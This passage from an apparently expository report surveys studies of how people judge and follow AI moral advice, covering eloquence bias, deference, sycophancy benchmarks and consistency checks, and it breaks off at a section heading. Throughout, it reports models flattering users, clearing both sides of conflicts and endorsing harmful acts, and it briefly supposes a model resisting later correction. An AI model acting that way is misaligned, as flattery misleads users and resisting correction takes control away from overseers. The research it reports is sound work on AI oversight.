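Preferring eloquent answers can be reasonable, because people who have thought a problem through can usually explain it better, and those who write well have often read and reasoned more. Hosking and colleagues counted fewer factual errors in complex answers, although the crowd workers did not notice the difference. GPT-4 may also have beaten the students because it reasoned better. Its answer about the robbery gave several distinct reasons. Readers in *Discerning What Matters* (2025) judged no model significantly worse than people on any of five parts of moral reasoning.

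Suppose 10 per cent of eloquent answers are flawed, compared with 30 per cent of plain ones. In 100 random pairs of one eloquent and one plain answer, we would expect only the plain answer to be flawed in 27 pairs and only the eloquent one in 7. A rater who always picked the eloquent answer would be right in 27 of those 34 pairs, or 79 per cent. With ten seconds per pair, she might not do better by reading the arguments.

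Her rule is much less useful for correcting a model. It can't help her find flaws in eloquent answers, or choose between answers once training on choices like hers has made them all eloquent.

Current models may already be close to that point. Kasat and colleagues found high-principled language in most responses, regardless of the model's size or how they phrased the instructions. They call this "moral ventriloquism" and suspect that models learn the language in alignment training without the reasoning behind it, though they note that their evidence is only correlational. Language that appears in nearly every answer cannot help a reviewer decide which answers to trust. It is more informative in human writing, because most people find it hard to write well about something they don't understand.

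### How to separate style from reasoning

Researchers could vary soundness and style independently by writing a sound and a flawed version of each argument, each in both a plain and an eloquent style. First, one group of people would list each text's premises and conclusion, to check that changing the style had not changed the argument. Then each reader in a separate group would see one of the four texts and say whether the reasoning had a fault. The plain and eloquent texts should also be the same length, as Aharoni and colleagues recommend for future work.

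The sound texts are essential, because eloquence could lower the detection rate in two ways. The numbers below are invented.

| Texts | Flawed texts flagged | Sound texts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| Eloquent, if it makes readers more lenient | 42% | 10% | 1.08 |
| Eloquent, if it hides the flaw | 35% | 20% | 0.46 |

If eloquent prose only makes readers more lenient, a developer could compensate by asking reviewers to report even slight doubts. If it makes the flaw harder to notice, those reports would mostly add false alarms, and reviewers would need other help, such as a plain summary of the argument to read before the original.

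That experiment would not show whether eloquence is a good guide to quality in real AI answers, because the researchers would decide how many of the eloquent texts were flawed. To find out, they could take a large sample of real answers and reduce each one to a list of its premises and conclusion. One group of experts would grade the lists without seeing the original prose, while another group rated the prose for eloquence alone. If the more eloquent answers had better arguments, a hurried rater would have some reason to prefer them. Researchers would have to repeat the test for each new model, since training on such preferences could weaken the link between eloquence and good argument.

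## Experiments on following AI moral advice

The raters in those studies only had to say which moral passage they thought was better. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice also has to decide whether to follow it. The daughter in the care-home example might accept the recommendation because she thinks about the stove and the night staff and finds these reasons convincing. Or she might defer to the chatbot, accepting the recommendation because it came from the chatbot, without judging the reasons herself. People can also do both, as when someone weighs the reasons, finds the choice close, and lets a trusted friend's opinion settle it.

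Whether readers weigh an AI's reasons or defer to its verdict matters for correction, because readers who defer can accept the verdict without noticing a bad or missing reason that weighing might reveal. Researchers have tried to distinguish weighing from deferring by keeping an AI's verdict the same while changing its reasons or the adviser's reputation.

### Contradictory advice about the trolley problem

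In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked the newly released chatbot several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and asked them about a trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger into its path. Most people approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

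The advice affected judgments in both versions. In the bridge version, 63 per cent of participants thought it right to push if ChatGPT's advice was for the sacrifice, compared with 25 per cent if it was against. When the researchers attributed the same answers to a moral adviser and removed all mention of ChatGPT, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent.

Many participants had apparently adopted the chatbot's view without realizing it. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. That share alone is consistent with the 38-point gap in the bridge version, which could arise if ChatGPT changed the minds of as few as 19 per cent of people in each group, close to the 20 per cent who said they would have judged differently. But if those 20 per cent had been the people the advice swayed, the judgments participants said they would have made without advice should have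 been the same in both groups. They still differed according to the advice, and for ChatGPT's advice the gap was no smaller than in the actual judgments.

The size of the effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who ignored the advice may have been less likely to remember it, so leaving out the other participants could make the advice seem more influential than it was.

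### Advice with the argument removed

The arguments in ChatGPT's answers may have persuaded people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* and published in final form in 2026 as *Justification optional*. The experiment used the bridge problem and two answers from ChatGPT, one on each side. Half of the 1,269 participants read a full answer, and the others read only the sentence with the recommendation.

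| Named source | Advice | Thought pushing was right, with the argument | Thought pushing was right, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sacrifice one | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Sacrifice one | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser | Don't | 18% | 19% |

None of the differences between the last two columns is large enough to rule out chance. Participants rated advice with an argument about two-thirds of a point more plausible on a scale from 0 to 6, but they were no more likely to follow it.

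Krügel and colleagues suggest that people take advice to escape a painful choice and find a justification afterwards. They note that participants who followed the advice gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral adviser, but rated the same words as more plausible when they came from ChatGPT. On this account, people who could not justify their choice by ChatGPT's authority gave its argument more credit instead. Participants may also have expected little of a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised.

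The experiment is weaker evidence of deference than it first appears, because the main argument for pushing is already in the question. Anyone can see that five deaths are worse than one, and most people find the rule against killing compelling. A recommendation without reasons might prompt readers to think of the reasons for that side and weigh them for themselves. To rule this out, researchers would need to vary how good the reasons are, as well as whether the advice includes any.

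### Good, missing and absurd reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, did this with more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 for it online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

In the first of three studies, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o. Some were told that GPT-4o had written it, while others believed the author was a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read unselfish advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but attributing the advice to him did not make it more persuasive.

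The second study gave half of its 490 participants strong reasons to distrust the adviser. All participants first judged a dilemma, then tried out AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with special instructions. It gave useful answers to one half and nonsense to the other. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the bad version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the bad version's advice at −33 and the good version's at 38. AdviceAI then gave both groups the same sensible-sounding advice about the original dilemma, and participants judged the dilemma again.

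AdviceAI's record of absurd advice lowered participants' trust in it and their stated willingness to follow it, but made no detectable difference to how far they moved towards its advice. This result doesn't yet show deference, since participants may have judged the argument for the last piece of advice on its merits.

The third study distinguished between these explanations by varying the reasons AdviceAI gave. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. One group read the same reasons as before, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another group read no reasons, only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma that kept the length similar. The last group read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

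With no reasons, people moved about 7 points towards the selfish option. With good reasons, they moved about 10 points, calculated from the reported averages. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, although people who read the good reasons said these had made them rethink their answers more. With absurd reasons, people moved about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal when they registered the study, and they advise caution about it.

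Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless they see a warning sign. They compare this to glancing over computer code or a routine email from an AI, checking only that it "seems good enough". On this view, people look at the reasons for a recommendation, but only to check for obvious faults.

The third study could have missed a modest advantage for good reasons, because Landes and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in the final answers, or roughly 8 points. The neutral summary also reminded readers that the laptop would sell for $300 instead of $200, which is the main reason for the selfish choice. As with the trolley problem, some readers may have weighed this reason even though the advice never presented it as one. Those readers would still have been thinking about the dilemma rather than checking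 the AI's argument, so they would be poorly prepared to report what was wrong with it.

### What this predicts for subtle errors

If Landes and colleagues are right, advice with a subtle moral error should persuade people about as well as sound advice, because nothing in it would make them suspicious. The care-home answer contains nothing odd, so it would easily pass as good enough. A reader who is only looking for something odd has no reason to think of the father's wishes.

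None of the three studies tested this prediction directly, because the reasons in the third were either respectable or ridiculous. The selfish advice about the laptop comes closest. It presents the online price as an opportunity and the uncle as likely to understand, but leaves out the seller's promise to him. Participants knew about the promise from the dilemma. In the first study, they rated selfish advice much lower than unselfish advice, at 39 against 79 out of 100. Yet in the later studies, people who read this kind of advice still moved towards it. So moral advice can influence people even when they think poorly of it.

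A direct test of the "good enough" account would be to add to the third study a fourth kind of advice that gives plausible reasons but contains one planted error, such as the claim that a promise to a relative doesn't count until money changes hands. If this advice shifted people's judgments as much as advice with good reasons did, that would support the account. The researchers should then ask participants whether the reasoning contained a mistake, because some may notice the error and follow the recommendation anyway.

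### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

People might still protect themselves by learning from experience which advisers to ignore. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that have known answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. Only some participants found out the correct answer after each conversation.

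In the third of four experiments, the last conversation was about a question the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it changed the participant's mind.

| | AI right in the first four conversations | AI wrong in the first four conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
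| Participants did not | 38% | 48% |

Feedback taught people to discount advice from an adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, that adviser persuaded 48 per cent of people and an adviser that had always been right persuaded 38 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, which used questions people were unsure about, the two advisers persuaded 89 and 90 per cent. Even with feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 61 per cent of people who were unsure of their answers.

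Participants without feedback had some ability to recognize the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81 per cent of the people it disagreed with when it argued for a true answer, but 48 per cent when it argued for a false one. Participants often resisted a false claim, but this did not make them more skeptical of the adviser's next claim. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable, unless some authority confirms it. That would also fit the second study by Landes and colleagues, in which people saw for themselves that AdviceAI talked nonsense but still moved towards its advice.

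People rarely get this kind of feedback on moral questions. Jones and colleagues note that in ordinary life, feedback may come late, have several possible causes, or, as with many interpersonal matters, never come. The daughter may wait months to see how her father settles in, and even if he is happy, that doesn't show she was right to decide without asking him first.

People might fail to learn about a bad moral adviser in the same way, but this is only an inference. Jones and colleagues say it isn't clear how well their results would carry over to ethics, where people may hold strong views tied to their identity. Such views might make people harder to mislead. In these experiments, false answers were at a disadvantage only with participants who were already confident. But people who ask for moral advice are often unsure, and if the error is a missing consideration, there is no false statement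 for them to resist.

Another of their results complicates the claim that reasons don't matter. A conversation with the AI changed people's minds 42 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a message that only gave an answer. Arguments may matter more when they tell people something they could not have worked out alone, as an explanation of a physics problem often does. The conversations also allowed the AI to answer objections and use social tactics such as flattery, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from the studies of trolley problems and laptops that AI arguments never persuade anyone.

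### Low trust doesn't prevent influence

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a person.

That distrust does little to protect people from being influenced by AI advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules rather than to the best overall outcome. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that people's trust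 in AI did not predict how much its advice influenced them. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were easier to influence, whether the advice came from ChatGPT or an expert.

The same was true when an AI argued against a judgment that people had already made. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 56 younger and 74 older adults judged the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem. They then read a ChatGPT argument, prepared in advance, against whichever judgment they had made. About 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37 per cent in the bridge version.

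Neither trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted who would reverse. In both versions, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse. In the switch version, so were people with less confidence in their first answer. Older adults reversed somewhat more often than younger ones, though the difference could be due to chance. In the bridge version, the older adults who reversed scored lower on most of the cognitive tests.

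Tamura and colleagues had no comparison group that read a person's counterargument or just answered again, so the AI may not have caused every reversal. Some people change their answers to hard questions when asked twice. Some participants may also have felt pressure from the experimenter, who reminded them of their first answer before showing them the objection. A reversal could also be as small as a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate".

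For developers, these results mean that trust surveys are a poor way to find out whether users would catch a model's moral errors. People could say they are deeply suspicious of AI advice and still be influenced by much of it.

### How reassuring it is that people reject nonsense

These experiments can be read hopefully, because people did not do whatever the AI told them. They turned against advice with absurd reasons, and in the third study by Landes and colleagues, ordinary advice moved them only 7 to 10 points out of 100 on average. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, found in one study that advice to follow moral rules changed people's decisions about sacrificing others, while advice to maximize the number of lives saved had little effect. When a human and an AI gave conflicting advice, participants followed the advice whose content they found more helpful. If a chatbot began to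 recommend something monstrous, people like these participants would probably refuse and some would complain.

However, Landes and colleagues had to instruct GPT-4o to write nonsense, because it would not normally defend a choice by citing fortune-telling squirrels. If readers catch only obvious absurdity, they are protected only from errors that modern chatbots seldom make. Training makes the problem worse if it removes only the errors that people report. Readers would then find very few errors, because training would already have removed the kinds they notice.

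Someone who knows that an adviser is usually right may do better by deferring to it than by trusting her own judgment, just as most patients do well to follow a good doctor. Philosophers who object to moral deference mostly argue that it stunts a person's moral understanding, not that it leads to bad decisions. But the case for relying on an adviser depends on knowing that it is reliable, and AdviceAI influenced participants in the second study by Landes and colleagues even though they had good evidence that it was not. Deferring users also cannot supply the evidence a developer would need to find out whether a model's moral advice deserves their trust.

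The evidence that people reject gross errors is fairly good, although it comes mainly from one study with extreme examples. The evidence that they accept subtle errors in moral advice is indirect, but the experiment by Park and colleagues makes it more convincing. Most people in that experiment missed omissions even when asked to look for errors.

### Taking advice and reviewing it

The share of people whom an AI persuades is a poor estimate of the share of reviewers who would miss its errors. If people follow moral advice partly to escape a painful choice, that motive should be weaker in a paid rater, who has to judge the answer but doesn't have to make the choice. A reviewer may also have instructions to look for faults.

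The two measures can give different results. Someone might notice that the care-home answer never mentions the father's wishes and still conclude that he should move. Someone else might reject the recommendation because she dislikes care homes, without noticing the omission. An experiment that records only their verdicts would wrongly suggest that the second person detected the error and the first did not.

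Still, a reviewer who reads an answer before forming her own view may adopt its verdict and then judge its reasons leniently because they support a conclusion she now shares. Deciding first may not fully protect her, since participants in the last two studies by Landes and colleagues had already given an answer before the AI advised them. The risk is probably greatest for ordinary users, who review answers only in the course of using them. The daughter, for example, has already used the answer to make up her mind when she clicks to say whether it helped.

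## Studies of AI answers that agree with the reviewer

The daughter in the care-home example probably leaned towards moving her father before she asked the chatbot. If it had recommended keeping him at home, she would have looked for mistakes in its answer, perhaps starting with the stove. Because it recommended what she already had in mind, she had no particular reason to look for any.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to affirm a user's views or actions whether or not they merit it. It drew wide public attention in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to ChatGPT. Sycophancy makes moral errors harder to correct because the person being flattered is the least inclined to object. Park and colleagues likewise found that people who agreed with a verdict reported fewer errors in the reasoning behind it.

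### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, people had endorsed what the user did or planned to do 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. Another 2,000 prompts came from posts on the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole? whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models found the writer not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work.

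Overall, the researchers report that AI affirms users' actions 49 per cent more often than people do. They apparently mean percentage points, since a relative increase over the forum's baseline of zero would be undefined. For the everyday advice and the harmful acts, they counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which were fewer than a third of a typical model's replies. They report that other ways of counting give the same pattern.

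A model that disagrees with a Reddit forum may have different moral standards, or it may be flattering the user. To tell the two apart, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, asked 11 models about both sides of the same conflicts. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each from the other person's point of view. In one post, a daughter asks whether she is wrong to refuse to help her mother after her mother told her she knew nothing. In the retold version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini sided with the daughter both times, while GPT-4o told both mother and daughter that they were not in the wrong. On average, the models cleared both sides in 48 per cent of pairs.

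This test doesn't require deciding who was right. But the mother and the daughter each see only one answer, and either answer could look reasonable on its own. Cheng, Yu and colleagues point out that people also favor evidence for what they already believe, which makes it even harder to tell from a single answer whether a model is too affirming.

The 48 per cent figure is probably too high. The models could say only that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong, so a model that blamed neither person would count as sycophantic. Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52 per cent of the retold stories had lost important details, and that the measured rate fell by 13 points when only pairs with faithful retellings were counted. *FIGS* (2026) argues that other parts of the benchmark, which score single replies, treat warmth as sycophancy, but it describes the two-sided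 test as more direct.

Newer models still clear both sides fairly often, and the rate depends on how people access them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave 1,000 of the pairs to four models, first through their public chat apps and again through the programming interfaces that developers use. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the programming interface. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so less often in the app, in 43 per cent of pairs compared with 82 per cent. According to a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96 per cent of studies of sycophancy test models mainly through programming interfaces, so the figures in those studies may not reflect what ordinary users see.

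### What affirmation does to people's judgment

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post that the forum had condemned and GPT-4o had excused, then read a reply that either excused or criticized them. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

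The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on 7-point scales after an affirming reply than after a critical one, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) |
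| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

People who received affirmation were 25 to 62 per cent more certain that they were right, and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those who were affirmed apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who were criticized. The tone of the reply and its supposed source had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Teaching reviewers to discount friendly language would therefore probably not help much.

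The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis and is weaker evidence than the main results. The care-home answer also leaves out the father's opinion, which suggests that sycophancy can cause omissions as well as hide them. Including his opinion would add little to an answer meant to justify what the daughter wants, and she has little reason to ask for it.

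Many participants did not seem to realize that the AI was flattering them. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that they found the flattering and critical versions objective at the same rate. This evidence is limited because the comparison is based on how often participants mentioned objectivity in their written comments (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint). Still, some called a flattering AI "fair" or "honest". Participants may have missed the flattery because the replies seldom said outright that the user was right and often sounded neutral or academic. For example, when someone had been pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, GPT-4o said this was unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

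These experiments had no neutral AI, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from feeling right and wanting to apologize, so the two results are compatible, but the second gives reason to doubt that affirmation alone has a large effect. This doubt matters less for correcting AI errors, because people reconsidered more after criticism than after affirmation, whichever of the two caused the difference.

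### The gap between accuracy and approval

Preference training would discourage sycophancy if people preferred answers that challenged them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested whether people do, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth had no special instructions.

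All four versions scored between 53 and 54 per cent on a general knowledge test, but they responded very differently when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. Another 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had drafted.

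| Instructions | Final accuracy under pressure | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Discussions that left people less confident | Words added to a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 19.4% | 13.9% | 14.7 |
| None | 59.6% | 24.6% | 3.6% | 8.9 |
| Be mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 40.7% | 7.0% | 6.7 |
| Be strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 62.7% | 9.7% | 8.8 |

In the policy discussions, people liked the accurate version least. On 5-point scales, they rated it about 0.8 points lower for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust than the version without special instructions. They did not rate the agreeable versions higher than the version without special instructions, perhaps because that version was already fairly sycophantic. In a separate test, it agreed with users' stated opinions 72 to 80 per cent of the time.

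Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of policy. Participants never had to choose between a true answer and a false one, so the results don't show that people prefer false answers. Participants may also have disliked how the accurate version expressed disagreement rather than the disagreement itself. But a developer who ranked the four versions by how respectful and satisfying users found them would put the most accurate one last.

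The last two columns modestly support the idea that disagreement makes people re-examine their work and opinions. The accurate version left people less confident almost four times as often as the version without instructions, and people who used it expanded their drafts the most. But the strongly agreeable version also reduced confidence fairly often, and after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the overall differences in confidence could be due to chance. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, and the longer emails were no better.

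Seeing several answers may make flattery easier to recognize. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Yet 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. Similarly, a rater could see which of two answers is more independent and still prefer the other.

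### Whether people can guard their own moral views

A reviewer can protect her values only if she notices when an answer departs from them. In the survey by Hall and colleagues, a hidden paper slip reversed some of people's stated moral opinions, and the results suggest that she often won't notice. Three independent readers later judged the transcripts of what participants had said, without knowing their original answers. By the readers' unanimous judgment, 53 per cent of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own opinion at least once. For example, someone who had said that governments should not monitor everyone's email to fight terrorism might explain a few minutes later why they should.

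Participants did have opinions on these questions, since the reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on a 9-point scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Participants immediately noticed 34 per cent of reversals when the statements were general principles and 49 per cent when they concerned current controversies in Sweden, mainly because politically active people noticed more of the latter. Knowing a particular issue well may therefore help people notice reversals more than having strong convictions does. Psychologists call the failure to notice such switches choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated it in a variety of domains.

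The participants had good reason to trust the altered page, since it seemed to be in their own handwriting. People have less reason to trust a chatbot's opinion, but a chatbot can also misstate what they think. Suppose the daughter writes that she worries about her children, and the answer begins, "Since you feel that your children have to come first". She might accept this as her view and defend it. None of these studies tested this. It would still be sensible for developers to record what reviewers think before they read an answer, and have someone else compare that record with the answer. Asking reviewers afterwards whether the answer fits their values would miss any change they had not noticed.

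### Errors that nearly everyone shares

Some moral errors may be so widespread that almost every reviewer would agree with an answer containing them. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that our society is probably guilty of at least one moral catastrophe, which he defines as serious wrongdoing that has a great many victims and involves much of society.

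Williams argues by induction from history. Almost every past society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. They had made real progress but couldn't see how much remained. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume that ours is the first generation to get everything right, especially since our parents' generation didn't come close.

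His other argument concerns the number of ways to go wrong. A society can be mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them, how to punish, what it owes the poor or what it owes future people. Suppose we are 95 per cent sure of being right on each of 15 independent issues. The chance that we are right about all of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so we should think it more likely than not that we are badly wrong about something. On many issues we could also err in either direction, for example by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. Such errors exclude each other, which makes it more likely that we are making at least one of them. If all 15 excluded one another, the chance of an error would rise from 54 to 75 per cent.

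The calculation is less secure if the possible errors occur together. Perhaps most of them depend on one doubtful assumption, for example that distant strangers have equal claims on us. In the extreme case, where all 15 are mistakes or none are, the chance of an error is only 5 per cent. Williams also assumes moral realism, though relativists could accept a weaker version in which a society unknowingly fails to live up to its own standards. The historical argument does not depend on the calculation, and it is strong enough to make an unrecognized error of this kind a serious possibility.

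If most people don't recognize a moral error, most reviewers won't flag it. Suppose the Romans could have asked a chatbot how to punish a runaway slave. Reviewers might have disagreed about whether the answer was too harsh, and some would have praised it for recommending mercy, but hardly any would have objected that it took slavery for granted. Under the earlier model of preference training, even if 2 per cent of raters had noticed, the flawed answer would still have received a higher reward than one condemning slavery, as long as the other raters preferred it more than about 51 per cent of the time. They would probably have preferred it far more often than that, since an answer condemning slavery would have struck most of them as bizarre. The chatbot would also have learned from Roman writing.

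Williams recommends getting better at discovering moral mistakes and staying able to act on what we discover. As a warning, he cites a US constitutional amendment that Congress passed in 1861, which would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery. It was never ratified. A model with today's values that resisted later correction could also make a moral mistake permanent, even if every reviewer today approved of the model.

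### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between a person and an AI is often evidence that both are right. Suppose a reviewer and a model each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 questions, they will agree on about 68 and both be right on 64 of those. So when the model agrees with the reviewer, she can be 94 per cent confident in her answer instead of 80 per cent, and can reasonably spend less time looking for faults.

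| Model's behavior | Questions on which they agree | Chance that she is right when they agree | Shared wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always judges independently | 68 | 94% | 4 |
| Repeats her view half the time | 84 | 86% | 12 |
| Always repeats her view | 100 | 80% | 20 |

If the model always repeats the reviewer's view, she learns nothing from its agreement. She can't tell from one conversation which row of the table describes her situation. Even if the model never flatters her, its agreement is also weak evidence when they both learned the same mistake from the same society.

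### What reviewers with opposed views can catch

Developers could show each answer to reviewers who disagree, so that at least one of them has a reason to look for faults. Suppose the daughter's brother wants their father to stay at home. He is likely to challenge the claim that no family can provide care at night. He will also mention their father's wish to stay, if he knows about it, because it helps his case. If the siblings compare their answers, they may find that the chatbot told each of them what they hoped to hear.

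Park and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this would help. If readers treat a right verdict like one they agree with and a wrong verdict like one they oppose, and miss errors independently, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one of two readers who agree with a verdict would catch a contradiction. With two readers on opposite sides, the chance rises to 88 per cent. For omissions, the figures are 48 and 49 per cent. The brother would do better than this at noticing omitted points that support his side, since he already knows what he wants to say.

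Reviewers also object to sound answers they disagree with, much as people in the same experiment flagged error-free explanations more often when the verdict was wrong. A developer would therefore need to ask reviewers what fault they found and have other people check it, instead of just counting objections.

The effect of raters' biases also depends on whose conversations they rate. If supporters of the mother and supporters of the daughter in the Reddit conflict rate the same answers, their biases may roughly cancel out. This doesn't happen when users rate their own conversations. The mother and the daughter each reward answers that clear them, so a model trained on both their ratings learns to clear whoever is asking. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that existing preference datasets reward sycophantic answers.

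Reviewers on opposite sides will still miss errors that neither side has a reason to raise. The brother and sister might argue for weeks about whether to hire a night carer, and both overlook that the wage they have in mind is too low to live on. Involving more relatives would help only if one of them thought about the carer. The victims of the errors that worry Williams are in a similar position, because hardly anyone in the society argues on their behalf.

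## Consistency checks on the same question put in different forms

Suppose the daughter asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home, and it tells her to move him. A week later she asks again and mentions that it is raining, and the chatbot tells her to keep him at home. The rain is irrelevant to the decision, so at least one of the answers is wrong.

In a consistency check, testers put the same moral question to a model in several forms and look for verdicts that cannot all be right. The ELEPHANT test did this by presenting both sides of a quarrel to the same model. Even careful reviewers can't see these contradictions if they read one answer at a time, but a program can find thousands of them.

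### How the method works

1. Testers choose a change that should make no moral difference. They might rename the father, reword a sentence or list the options in the opposite order.
2. They put the original and the changed version to the model in separate conversations, so that it can't see its earlier answer.
3. They compare the verdicts. The share of pairs in which the verdict changes is the flip rate.
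4. They repeat the original question without changing anything, because a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, and subtract the flip rate that this produces.

For example, if the verdict changes in 18 of 100 reworded pairs, but repeating the question word for word changes it in 5 of 100, the rewording accounts for about 13 of the 18 changes.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes consistency checks for AI systems whose answers people cannot grade. It adapts the method from metamorphic testing, which checks software by comparing several runs of a program. One example is Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess so well that no person can reliably grade its assessment of a position. But even a novice knows that rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues found positions in which rotating or mirroring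 the board changed the program's estimate of a player's chances by up to 69 per cent.

The two versions can have different right answers, as long as people know how those answers should be related. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. People can see that this is a mistake without knowing who deserves bail. Similarly, if a chatbot advises keeping the father at home, it should not switch to advising that he be moved when the question is changed to make him refuse more firmly to leave.

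### What a flip rate proves

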